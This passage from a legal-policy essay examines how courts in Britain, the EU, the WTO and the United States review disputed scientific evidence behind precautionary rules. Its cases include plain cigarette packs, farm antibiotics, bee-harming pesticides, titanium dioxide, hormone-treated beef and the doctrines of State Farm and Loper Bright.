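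The companies also disputed the value of peer review. They said reviewers usually read an article without reanalysing the data, whereas in court the other side's experts examine everything. They were right about what reviewers usually do, and the judge's own example supports them. Diethelm and Farley exposed the dispute about Kaul and Wolf by reworking the data, which depended more on the work being checkable than on any journal approving it before publication.

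But the companies' case for testing the evidence in court was weaker. The parties had submitted nearly 30 expert reports, and most of the evidence appeared only in written arguments and footnotes. A judge does not have months to take a model apart and rerun it with other assumptions, and would need the technical skill to do so. Exchanging expert reports is useful only if someone competent can decide between them.

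Another dispute concerned a study of the companies' own submissions to the 2012 consultation. Hatchard and colleagues counted 77 documents that the companies had cited to show that plain packs would not work. Only 17 were about plain packs, and 14 of those had links to the industry and had not been peer-reviewed. The companies replied that funding does not decide whether evidence is sound, and that otherwise the same objection would apply to government-funded research. This reply is fair, but it does not explain why so few of the documents were about plain packs.

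### The appeal

BAT, JTI, Imperial and the tipping-paper makers appealed, but Philip Morris did not. The Court of Appeal heard the appeals over four days in October 2016. By the hearing, the companies had dropped their complaint that the consultation was unlawful, but they still disputed how the High Court had treated their evidence and whether the rules were proportionate. In *Tobacco Packaging Appeals*, Lewison, Beatson and Richards (2016) called the High Court judgment "a tour de force" but thought it much longer than necessary or desirable. They dismissed the appeals on 30 November, and in April 2017 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

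The companies' complaint about "limited weight" also involved the standard of review. In the judgment, Green said the government was "entitled" to find the evidence below standard, which leaves room for another reasonable official to disagree. In his four-page summary of the judgment, *British American Tobacco & others -v- Department of Health*, Green (2016) went further and called the government "correct", which he could do because he had examined the evidence himself.

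### How much depended on tobacco

The judge took his tests from ordinary scientific practice, the guidance of competition regulators and the rules of the English courts, and insisted that he had not invented a special rule for tobacco companies. But he said that meeting these tests was "at a premium" in this case because of the industry's record.

That record is unusual. US litigation had forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that now total about 50 million pages. In 2006, after a nine-month trial in Washington, Judge Kessler found that the companies had marketed cigarettes to young people while publicly denying it. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which 180 countries have joined, requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. The judge in the British case knew of no other treaty that treats a whole industry this way.

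The third test depends most on this history. Without the American documents, he would have had little reason to doubt a company that said it had done no research, and he could not have shown that its public statements differed from its private ones. Industries that keep most of their records private, including AI developers, have no comparable public archive. A regulator could still ask them for documents, but it would have less reason to treat a missing document as suspicious. The tests on contrary literature and checkability do not depend on past conduct, so they would apply most easily to other industries.

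It probably mattered even more that nobody disputed the harm of smoking. Parliament knew that smoking kills, so even a small fall in smoking was worthwhile, and an ineffective rule would have done the public little harm. The evidence only had to show how people respond to a pack, and asking them is a reasonable way to begin finding out. The American regulator could not have settled whether the gas from foam insulation caused cancer by interviewing residents, no matter how many interviews it held.

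When a regulator considers a precautionary rule on a new product, it is often uncertain both whether the product is dangerous and whether the rule would help. The British case is a good precedent for using qualitative evidence on whether the rule would help, but it offers much less support to a regulator who has only opinions about whether the product is dangerous.

### Did plain packs reduce smoking?

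The Australian government's review of 2016 gave the first substantial estimate. Its economist found that the share of people who smoked averaged 19.4 per cent in the 34 months before plain packs and 17.2 per cent in the 34 months after. She attributed about 0.55 percentage points of the fall to the new packs, which also carried larger picture warnings, so the estimate covers both changes. It is about half the 1-point fall that the median expert had predicted for a shorter period, but it is within the experts' range. The economist worked for a government that was defending the policy, and the tobacco companies disputed her analysis in the British case.

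In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, concluded cautiously that plain packs may reduce smoking. Its evidence on smoking rates came only from Australia. Hammond co-wrote the review, so anyone who thought him biased in court would have the same objection to it.

Britain's own figures are harder to interpret. The share of adults who smoked fell from about 16 per cent in 2016 to about 12 per cent in 2023, but over the same period taxes rose, many smokers switched to e-cigarettes, and the sale of small packs ended. The companies had predicted more smoking with plain packs than without them. The fall does not strictly refute that, but it means any increase caused by plain packs was smaller than the decrease from everything else. The Australian estimate is better evidence against the companies because it tries to separate the effect of the packs from that of price, though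 it still depends on a model of the kind they disputed.

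## Scientific committees and dissenting experts in EU and trade law

The main expert reviews supported the British government when it defended plain cigarette packs. In December 1998, by contrast, the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, banned a farm antibiotic even though the EU's own scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk. Pfizer, the drug's only producer worldwide, sued. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court, now called the General Court, set out when regulators may act under the precautionary principle and how they must respond to scientists who disagree with them.

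### An antibiotic in animal feed

For many years farmers had added very low doses of antibiotics to feed so that animals would grow faster and eat less. One of these antibiotics, virginiamycin, belongs to the streptogramins, a class that doctors can also use to treat human infections. Since the 1970s scientists had warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant to such drugs and that the resistance could pass to people, for instance through food.

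Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed, relying mainly on a report by its Veterinary Laboratory. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, notes that the report conceded there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins. The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition reviewed the Danish evidence and concluded in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and that a full risk assessment was impossible until researchers had measured how much resistance passed from livestock to people.

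A week later Denmark submitted a study on live rats, with new evidence that antibiotic resistance could pass from animals to humans. The committee replied only that the study "did not bring new information to the subject". The Council still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. It left four more on the market and described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

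Pfizer complained that the Council had pursued "zero risk" and had put politics before science. The court agreed that zero risk was not a lawful aim, since nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a regulator needs more than "mere conjecture", and there must be some probability of harm. But it need not wait for conclusive evidence, and it may decide for itself how much risk is too much, considering how severe and how reversible the harm would be. The judges called resistance to antibiotics "virtually irreversible", which helped to justify acting on incomplete evidence.

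The regulator must also obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, from experts who are competent, independent and open about their reasoning. The Council had no proper opinion on the newest evidence, the rat study. The committee's one-line reply did not count as a scientific opinion because it gave no reasons. A second committee, made up of the member states' representatives, had also looked at the study, but it was not independent and did not publish its analysis. The court nevertheless made an exception for the Council because the first committee's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had informed it well enough. That was generous, given how much weight the judges put on expert advice elsewhere in the ruling.

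### When a regulator departs from its committee

The court held that the committee only advises, so the Council could reject its opinion. If it did, it had to explain why, point by point, with reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question". It could rely on other studies or a further expert opinion, provided they carried as much weight as the advice it rejected.

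The committee had said that nobody knew how much resistance passed to humans and that the data did not justify a ban. The first is a scientific claim, which the Council largely accepted. The second depends on how long a government should wait while a medicine may be losing its effectiveness, and scientists have no special authority on that. The judges remarked that committee members have scientific legitimacy but neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility. By the same reasoning, the European Commission, the EU's executive, would probably have to respond to advice from its scientific panel under the AI Act but not have to follow it.

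Segnana welcomed the arrangement because it keeps politicians in charge while giving judges something to check. But the judges test only whether the regulator's reasoning is coherent, and a capable official can usually write a coherent argument for a decision already made. The duty to give reasons still helps a company, because the company can challenge a stated reason in ways it could not challenge an unexplained preference.

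The Court of First Instance went further in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided the same day. The Council had banned a second antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without consulting the scientific committee about it. The court accepted this because existing research on related antibiotics and reports from international bodies covered the same danger.

A committee may also favor a looser rule than the regulator does. The EU's veterinary medicines committee recommended allowing the hormone progesterone in farm animals without a residue limit, and a lower EU court held the EU liable for damages because the Commission had not acted on the recommendation in time. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, faulted that ruling because the lower court had not explained why the Commission had to follow one committee when other sources disagreed.

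### Bee-harming pesticides

The Council had withdrawn an existing approval for virginiamycin, and the neonicotinoid pesticides raised the question of who must prove what in that situation. Under EU pesticide law, a company seeking approval for a substance must show that it meets the safety criteria. Bayer and Syngenta had obtained approvals for three neonicotinoids, which farmers mostly applied as a seed coating. In 2012 researchers reported that doses too small to kill a honeybee outright could stop it from finding its way back to the hive. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on pesticides, to reassess the risk. In 2013 the Commission barred the three substances from crops such as maize and rapeseed but still allowed them on others, such as sugar beet.

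In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court put the burden of proof on the Commission, which had to show that the substances no longer met the criteria. It could do this by showing that newer science or stricter law had undermined its original conclusion, and both the science and the law had changed. Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions on use* reports that the EU had tightened its requirements on bees since 2011, so that a substance passed only if bees' exposure was negligible or if it had no unacceptable effects on their colonies. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, the Commission "has succeeded in demonstrating" that, given the risks EFSA found, the substances failed this test.

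The burden of persuasion was thus on the regulator, but the strict criteria made it fairly light. The Commission had to prove only that nobody could any longer say with confidence that neonicotinoids weren't killing colonies; it did not have to prove that they were. A legislature can make regulation much easier by changing what the regulator has to prove, without shifting the burden.

Bayer appealed and lost in May 2021, and both Bayer and PAN Europe, a group that campaigns against pesticides, exaggerated what the judgment allowed. Bayer's spokesperson complained, in Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021), that the Commission now had "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. PAN Europe was delighted, and took the judgment to mean that the Commission may ban a pesticide whenever there are doubts about its toxicity. The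 Commission does need only slight evidence to reopen an approval, much as the American EPA does to order tests. But a review does not take a product off the market, and the Commission still has to show that the criteria are not met before restricting anything.

The Commission also has to consider the consequences of its restrictions. On the day of the 2018 ruling, the same court largely annulled the Commission's restrictions on fipronil, another pesticide that can harm bees, because the Commission had not assessed the costs of acting compared with doing nothing. The Commission had promised such an assessment in its guidance on the precautionary principle.

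### Titanium dioxide: a mistake about density

The Council beat Pfizer after rejecting its committee's advice. The Commission lost a case about titanium dioxide after following its committee's advice.

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paints, plastics and cosmetics. In 2016 the French health agency proposed classifying it as a carcinogen, and in 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's Risk Assessment Committee supported this for inhaled titanium dioxide. The Commission adopted the classification in 2019. It covered powder in which at least 1 per cent of the particles measured 10 micrometres or less (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). Manufacturers and users challenged the classification, and the General Court annulled it in November 2022.

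The committee had relied mainly on an experiment in which rats that breathed the dust for a long time developed lung tumours. Such results are hard to interpret because, beyond a certain volume of dust, a rat's lungs can no longer clear it, and almost any fine, insoluble dust may then cause inflammation and tumours. The committee therefore calculated how full the rats' lungs had been and decided that the overload was acceptable.

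The committee converted the mass of titanium dioxide dust into a volume by dividing it by the density of a solid particle, about 4.3 grams per cubic centimetre. But particles this small stick together in clumps with air between them, which makes the clumps less dense. If a clump had half the density of a solid particle, for example, the same mass of dust would fill twice the volume. The committee had therefore probably underestimated how overloaded the lungs were, and so had overestimated how much the tumours showed about titanium dioxide itself. The General Court held that the committee had left out a relevant factor by ignoring the clumping, and that the Commission had made a "manifest error" by adopting the committee's conclusion.

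*The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) gives the court's second reason. The classification applies only to substances with an "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, and the judges thought a danger that arises only when large amounts of fine dust overwhelm the lungs did not qualify.

France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had gone beyond what a court may review, according to Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*. The objection is serious because EU courts are not supposed to choose between scientific opinions, and deciding which density to use looks very much like science. The best answer is that the committee itself had chosen to calculate the overload, so the judges could check whether it had used all the relevant facts without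 having a view on whether the pigment causes cancer. In August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on this ground, without reviewing the finding about intrinsic properties.

*On Crosswords and Jigsaw Puzzles*, an article on the epistemic limits of the EU courts, examines how likely judges are to form an independent and reliable opinion of specialist evidence. They probably do best with errors that, like this one, an outsider can follow once someone has pointed them out. They might miss an equally serious flaw hidden in a statistical model.

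The judgment did not declare titanium dioxide safe. In 2022 the EU withdrew approval for its use as a food colouring because EFSA could no longer rule out that it damages DNA. Food law requires additives to be shown to be safe, so this doubt was enough to withdraw approval, even though the same kind of doubt was too weak to justify a cancer label.

### Minority science in trade law

Governments also have to defend precautionary rules against other governments. The SPS Agreement, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, covers food safety and animal and plant diseases. A government may choose how much protection it wants, but it must base its rules on a risk assessment and may not keep them without sufficient scientific evidence. A three-person panel, usually advised by scientists, hears each dispute, and a standing Appellate Body was set up to hear appeals on points of law.

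The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the Appellate Body corrected the panel on the burden of proof, holding that the complaining government must make a plausible case against the rule before the other side has to defend it. It also held that a risk assessment need not reflect the majority view among scientists. Responsible governments usually follow mainstream opinion, it said, but may in good faith act on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially where the risk is life-threatening.

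The EU still lost the hormones case because its general studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer but did not deal with the tiny residues left in meat. Its most useful support came from Dr George Lucier, one of the panel's own advisers. He estimated that of every million women alive in America and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, one of them from eating meat from cattle given oestrogen. The Appellate Body gave this little weight because he had not done or supervised any research on hormone residues in meat. A government can therefore rely on a minority of scientists, but they must have studied the risk that the rule addresses. Mr Justice Green's tests for expert evidence in the plain-packaging case are stricter in one respect, because he also expected experts to address opposing research.

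### Uncertain evidence and insufficient evidence

The SPS Agreement makes an exception where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". A government may then adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, as long as it looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

Japan tried to use the exception for insufficient evidence to protect its orchards from fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. It accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards that were surrounded by a 500-metre disease-free zone and inspected three times a year. The United States replied that ripe, healthy-looking apples had never spread fire blight. In *Japan – Apples* (2003) the Appellate Body ruled against Japan. Scientists had studied the disease for about two hundred years, and there was plenty of evidence on fruit. Japan argued that important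 questions were still open, but the Appellate Body answered that the exception covers insufficient evidence, not uncertainty, and that the two concepts "are not interchangeable". Evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, whether in numbers or in words.

Suppose velarin, the invented varnish additive with a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, were a food additive instead. Although very uncertain, that estimate is an assessment, so a government could not use the exception and would have to defend a ban as a reasonable response to a 40 per cent risk. If nobody had ever tested velarin, the exception would be available.

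The virginiamycin ban might have fitted the exception quite well. The EU's committee had written that a full risk assessment was impossible without figures on the transfer of antibiotic resistance, and the Council had promised to review the ban when research was finished. A complaining government could still have argued that a qualitative assessment was possible.

### Who advises the judges

After losing at the WTO in 1998, the EU kept its hormone ban, and the United States and Canada retaliated with extra tariffs. The EU then paid for new studies and in 2003 rewrote the ban, making it permanent for one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and provisional for five others. It asked the WTO to rule that the tariffs should end.

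In *Continued Suspension* (2008), two of the panel's scientific advisers had helped to write the international assessments that found the hormones safe. The EU argued that those assessments were inadequate, so the two men were being asked to judge criticism of their own work. The Appellate Body held that their appointment had denied the EU a fair hearing. It accepted that experts with experience of official committees are often the best qualified, but found the conflict here too direct. This problem will often arise in fields with few specialists, because those who know the subject best have usually already taken a public position on it.

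The Appellate Body also thought the panel should have asked its advisers whether the EU's view came from a qualified and respected source, whether the work behind it was rigorous enough to count as reputable science, whether the reasoning was coherent, and whether the conclusions justified the ban. Instead, the panel had in effect used them to work out which scientists were right. Advisers could help with these four questions but could not replace the EU's assessment with their own.

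| | Whose experts count | What the regulator must answer | How closely judges look |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU courts | The official committee first, then others of equal scientific weight | The committee's reasoning if it departs from the advice, and every relevant factor even if it follows it | For manifest errors, without choosing between scientific opinions |
| WTO, ordinary measure | Any qualified and respected source, including a minority | Whether the science concerns the specific risk and supports the rule | For coherent reasoning and reputable science, without choosing the better view |
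| WTO, provisional measure | The same | Why an adequate assessment is not yet possible, and what it is doing to find out more | Whether the evidence really is too thin for an assessment |

The Appellate Body found the hearing unfair, so it could not decide whether the rewritten ban was lawful. The governments settled the dispute themselves. The EU kept the ban but agreed in 2009 to admit more American beef from untreated cattle, and it made a similar deal with Canada in 2011. The Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of its members. A government that loses before a panel can now usually block the ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear, unless it has joined the separate appeal arrangement that the EU and some other WTO members created in 2020.

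## How American courts review disputed science

American judges reviewing a safety rule have much the same task as the EU judges who reviewed the ban on virginiamycin in animal feed. They have to decide whether the regulator handled the science properly, without choosing between the scientists. Their main instructions come from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them.

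Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court must set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", abuses the agency's discretion or otherwise breaks the law. This test applies to nearly every rule that an agency makes by publishing a proposal and taking comments. When an agency acts after a formal hearing, the court must also check that "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings. Congress has added the substantial-evidence requirement to several safety laws, including those behind the foam and asbestos bans.

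### Two tests that mostly overlap

Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable person might accept as enough to support a conclusion. The substantial-evidence test covers facts, while the arbitrary-and-capricious test also covers the reasoning from those facts to the rule. Suppose a regulator finds that velarin, the invented varnish additive, more likely than not causes cancer, and bans it. Under the first test, a judge asks whether a reasonable person could have reached that finding from the rat and worker studies. Under the second, the judge also asks whether the regulator gave a sensible reason for choosing a ban over a warning label.

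In 1984 Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that the "substantial evidence" and "arbitrary or capricious" tests are "one and the same" in the factual support they require, because a finding without substantial evidence is arbitrary. Many courts agree, but some judges still treat the tests differently. The D.C. Circuit itself thought Congress wanted a more searching review of chemical test rules, and the Fifth Circuit examined the foam and asbestos bans very closely. In practice, the strictness of review depends at least as much on the court and the state of the agency's record as on which test the statute names.

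The arbitrary-and-capricious test used to demand much less of agencies. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) describes a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an agency's order because its lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. The agency did not have to make findings, explain itself or point to evidence. A year later, Justice Cardozo wrote that an order could be unwise and still stand, as long as it was not "the expression of a whim".

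### Seat belts, airbags and the duty to explain

The modern version of this review dates from a 1983 dispute over car safety. Too few Americans wore seat belts, so in 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install "passive restraints", beginning with large cars in the 1982 model year. These devices work without the occupant doing anything, and carmakers could choose either airbags or automatic belts attached to the car door. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's car-safety agency, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

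In 1981, with a new president in office and the car industry in difficulty, NHTSA repealed the requirement before it took effect. The agency still believed that the devices worked. But it had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, and they now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent. Owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use, and that the benefit was too doubtful to justify a cost of about $1 billion. State Farm, a car insurer, sued.

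In this case the carmakers defended the agency, and argued that courts should review a repeal as lightly as a decision never to regulate. The Supreme Court disagreed. White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, held that repealing a safety standard requires as much justification as adopting one. He listed four faults that normally make a rule arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
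- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
- Its explanation is too implausible to pass as a difference of view or a product of expertise.

NHTSA had committed the second fault. If the problem was that carmakers had chosen detachable belts, the agency could have required airbags, but it had never considered doing so. All nine justices agreed on this, and five of them also rejected the agency's reasoning about belts. People have to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, so people who do nothing stay protected. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary, NHTSA had ignored this "critical difference" and never explained why it did not require belts that owners could not detach.

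In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Assn. of United States, Inc. v. State Farm*, the four dissenters thought NHTSA's view of the belts was reasonable. Rehnquist, one of the four, wrote that a change of administration is a perfectly good reason to reconsider a rule's costs and benefits. But he still wanted an explanation about airbags, because NHTSA had given none.

State Farm also limits how an agency can use uncertainty to justify a decision. The Court accepted that an agency may repeal a rule because of serious doubts about its benefits, if the record supports those doubts. But the agency cannot simply recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it has, and it should normally say why it is acting before looking for more. The same applies to a regulator that cites uncertainty as a reason for a precautionary rule. The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA,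 eventually required passive restraints, with a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief.

### When experts disagree

Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court had been much more lenient with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Baltimore Gas & Elec. Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). To save time in licensing reactors, the NRC had drawn up a standard table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel. One of its assumptions was that radioactive waste would not leak after permanent burial, although nobody had yet built a permanent repository. The D.C. Circuit rejected the table, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

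In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, decided 8 to 0, O'Connor (1983) wrote that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential". Agencies have quoted the passage ever since, usually without the facts of the case. According to Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, the NRC had made conservative estimates of the environmental risks and disclosed the literature showing how uncertain safe disposal of nuclear waste was. NHTSA had no comparable defence, since it needed no special expertise to consider requiring airbags.

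In Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Army Corps of Engineers' decision not to redo part of its environmental study for a dam it was building on Elk Creek in Oregon. Environmental groups wanted the study redone because of two documents. A memo by two state biologists suggested that the dam would harm downstream fish more than the Corps had said, and a federal soil survey suggested that the water would be muddier. The Corps reviewed both documents, consulted outside experts who criticized the memo's methods, and decided that the new information changed little. The Court said that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on "the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts", even if a judge would have found the other side more convincing.

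Companies therefore rarely win by producing an expert with better credentials. They have a better chance if they can show that the agency ignored their expert, or that its own experts were unqualified or did not support the decision. American law demands less here than EU law, under which a regulator that rejects its scientific committee's advice must give reasons of equal scientific quality. But the Corps won because it had taken the memo seriously. The justices said it had a duty to look hard at the new evidence, whatever it concluded.

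### The duty to answer comments

The APA requires agencies to invite comments on a proposed rule and to publish a "concise general statement" of the final rule's basis and purpose. Courts have interpreted these requirements broadly, so agencies must also publish the data they rely on early enough for people to criticise it, and must respond to well-supported criticism.

In 1977, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, refused to enforce a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule against a whitefish producer. The rule required producers of smoked fish to heat it to a high temperature to prevent botulism. The court refused because the FDA had not published the scientific studies behind the rule or answered the industry's comment that the treatment would make smoked whitefish unsaleable.

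Ohio v. EPA (2024) shows that failing to answer one comment can seriously hurt an agency's case. The Clean Air Act requires each state to have a plan to stop its pollution from harming the air in downwind states. The EPA proposed to reject the plans of 23 states and impose a single federal plan on them. It had judged the cost-effectiveness of its limits on the assumption that all 23 states would take part. The unanswered comment, as Hickman and colleagues summarise it, was that the EPA would have to redo this analysis if some states dropped out.

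States were already challenging the rejections, and appeals courts had suspended some of them. The EPA finalised the plan anyway and added a clause keeping it in force for the remaining states if others left. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, 12 of the 23 had left, at least temporarily. Five justices blocked enforcement while the litigation continued. In their view, the clause showed that the EPA knew about the problem but did not explain why the same limits made sense for fewer states.

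Justice Barrett wrote for the four dissenters that nobody had shown the limits would have been different if a state left. The EPA's documents suggested that it had set them from national data on each industry. The majority replied that the government had not made this argument. If Barrett was right, the EPA lost because it left out a few paragraphs it could easily have written. Companies that oppose a rule have good reason to submit many detailed comments, since the agency must find and answer every important one.

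The duty to publish data may be less secure than the duty to answer comments. In 2008 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote that the duty to publish data "stands on a shaky legal foundation" because the text of the APA does not mention it. He applied it only because earlier rulings bound him. He has been on the Supreme Court since 2018 and could vote to abolish it.

### Why the courtroom test for experts does not apply

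Federal trial judges screen expert testimony more strictly. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to admit scientific testimony only if it is relevant and reliable. Judges may ask whether other scientists can test the theory, whether it has passed peer review, what its error rate is and whether the field accepts it.

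Agencies do not have to meet the Daubert test because the justices were interpreting the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials. The test protects jurors from impressive but unsound witnesses. An agency writing a rule has no jury, and its own scientists can discount a weak study. Companies have asked courts to extend Daubert, and so has the Sierra Club, an environmental group. In the 1990s it used the test to challenge the ecology behind the Forest Service's plans for two Wisconsin forests, but an appeals court refused to apply it.

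Raul and Dwyer (2003), in *Regulatory Daubert*, proposed that judges apply the *Daubert* principles when they review agency rules. They argued that if a company facing one plaintiff is entitled to sound science, the public should be entitled to it before a rule binds the whole country. Judges would examine an agency's methods but leave the conclusions and the policy to the agency. Agencies would have to identify their most reliable evidence and disclose their assumptions, policy choices and gaps in the facts. Raul and Dwyer thought this approach was consistent with *State Farm*, but acknowledged that no court had directly adopted it and that two had refused to.

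The proposal's best part is its demand for disclosure, which would help critics of lax rules as much as critics of strict ones. But trial judges usually apply *Daubert* to one expert at a time, while a precautionary rule often rests on several imperfect studies that point the same way, as the lead rule in *Ethyl* did. A judge who tested each study separately might reject them all. This approach would also undermine test rules, such as the one for 2-ethylhexanoic acid, which often rest on flawed studies because their purpose is to obtain better ones.

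Congress has since adopted a milder version for chemicals. Since 2016 the Toxic Substances Control Act has required the EPA to use the "best available science" and to consider, among other things, how clearly a study reports its methods and whether anyone has independently verified it. The agency weighs these factors, so a study that does badly on one can still count.

### Policy presented as science

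Raul and Dwyer drew on an older criticism of agencies. Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, argued that regulators exaggerate the role of science in their decisions to avoid responsibility for the policy choices. For example, to estimate the cancer risk to people from low doses of formaldehyde, regulators must choose an assumption for extrapolating from tumours in animals at high doses. The agency then publishes a precise limit, and only specialists can tell which part of it was a policy choice.

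In her view, agencies do this because it helps them both politically and in court. When judges defer most on scientific questions, an agency's lawyers have a reason to present every decision as scientific. In *Science, Agencies, and the Courts* (Elliott, Raul and colleagues, 2001), a published panel discussion, the EPA's former general counsel, Donald Elliott, traced this incentive to Baltimore Gas. He said he could not recall one meeting with the head of the EPA that included a significant discussion of the underlying science, and that lawyers who had often not attended then wrote a scientific justification. He thought courts should not defer to an agency's expertise if all its scientists had dissented.

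Wagner proposed that agencies be required to separate their scientific findings from their policy choices, and that judges check whether they had done so accurately. Elliott had more confidence in reforming the EPA, for instance by giving its science office a veto, and doubted that Daubert was the solution.

The incentive is real, but courts do not always reward the practice. In Elliott's own example, the EPA kept a goal of zero chloroform in drinking water even though its scientists accepted that low doses were safe, and the D.C. Circuit set the goal aside. A court also struck down the CPSC's foam ban despite the agency's precise cancer estimate. In Baltimore Gas, the Supreme Court called the assumption of no leaks a "policy judgment" but upheld it. An agency that admits to making a policy choice therefore faces less legal risk than its lawyers may fear, provided that the statute leaves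 the choice to the agency.

### Who decides what after 2024

That condition has become more important since Loper Bright (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference. Under that doctrine, named after a 1984 case, courts deferred to agencies on the meaning of statutes. The justices relied on the APA, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the law was new.

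Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) did not remove deference to agencies on facts and policy, which the Court noted the APA requires. The justices emphasised this deference in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit found the study inadequate because it did not say enough about the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part disagreed. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion said that courts should ask only whether an agency's choice was "reasonable and reasonably explained", and should not micromanage it. The law in that case requires agencies only to study environmental effects, so a company could argue that courts should review a rule restricting its product more closely.

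The table applies the two rulings to a ban on the additive velarin, under a law that allows a ban if an additive causes cancer at the doses people are exposed to at home.

| Question | Kind of question | What the judges do |
|---|---|---|
| Does "home" include a garage workshop? | Law | Decide for themselves |
| Is a 25 per cent chance of cancer enough for a ban? | Law | Decide for themselves |
| Do the rat and worker studies support the agency's estimate? | Fact | Ask whether a reasonable person could accept it |
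| Should the agency ban velarin or require a label, if the law allows either? | Policy | Ask whether the choice is reasonable and explained |

The second row matters most for precautionary rules. Courts no longer defer to a regulator on how much risk a statute requires, the central dispute in *Ethyl* and *Benzene*, unless Congress left that judgement to the agency. They still defer on whether the evidence shows that much risk. The change probably strengthens the incentive that Wagner described for agencies to present disputed choices as scientific findings, because courts may still review those findings leniently.

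Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, warns that judges can confuse the two steps. If they begin by asking whether a rule is reasonable, they may end up deferring to the agency on what the law means. He therefore wants judges to settle the agency's authority first, without deference, and then be very lenient about how it used that authority. He criticises several decisions, including one by a Rhode Island court that reconsidered one of the fishing cases. The opposite mistake is just as possible. A judge who treats a dispute about toxicology as a dispute about the meaning of "unreasonable" will end up choosing between the scientists.

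The line between science, policy and law is not always clear. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025), Howard Shelanski, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, gave the example of coal dust. How often a given concentration causes silicosis is a scientific question, but which concentration is "dangerous" is a policy question. After *Loper Bright*, a company could also argue that the meaning of "dangerous" is a legal question.

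### Counting the rules that fell

Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, examined lower-court decisions from the first six months after the ruling. She collected all 111 federal appeals decisions that cited it and the 121 trial-court decisions that discussed it seriously, then sorted them by what the court had reviewed and who had won. In direct challenges to new rules, courts fully upheld the rule in 6 decisions and suspended, blocked, cancelled or sent it back to the agency in 31, so the government lost about 84 per cent of the time. Agency orders, such as permits and penalties, survived in 54 decisions and failed at least partly in 22, a success rate of 71 per cent.

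The 84 per cent is not the chance that a new rule will fall:

- Nobody sues over most rules, and Craig's sample contains only decisions that cited Loper Bright.
- She counted decisions, not rules. Several of the 16 suspensions and injunctions concerned a single rule on gender identity in schools.
- Those 16 decisions were also provisional, and the government could still win later.
- Some courts ruled on other grounds, and Craig thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway.

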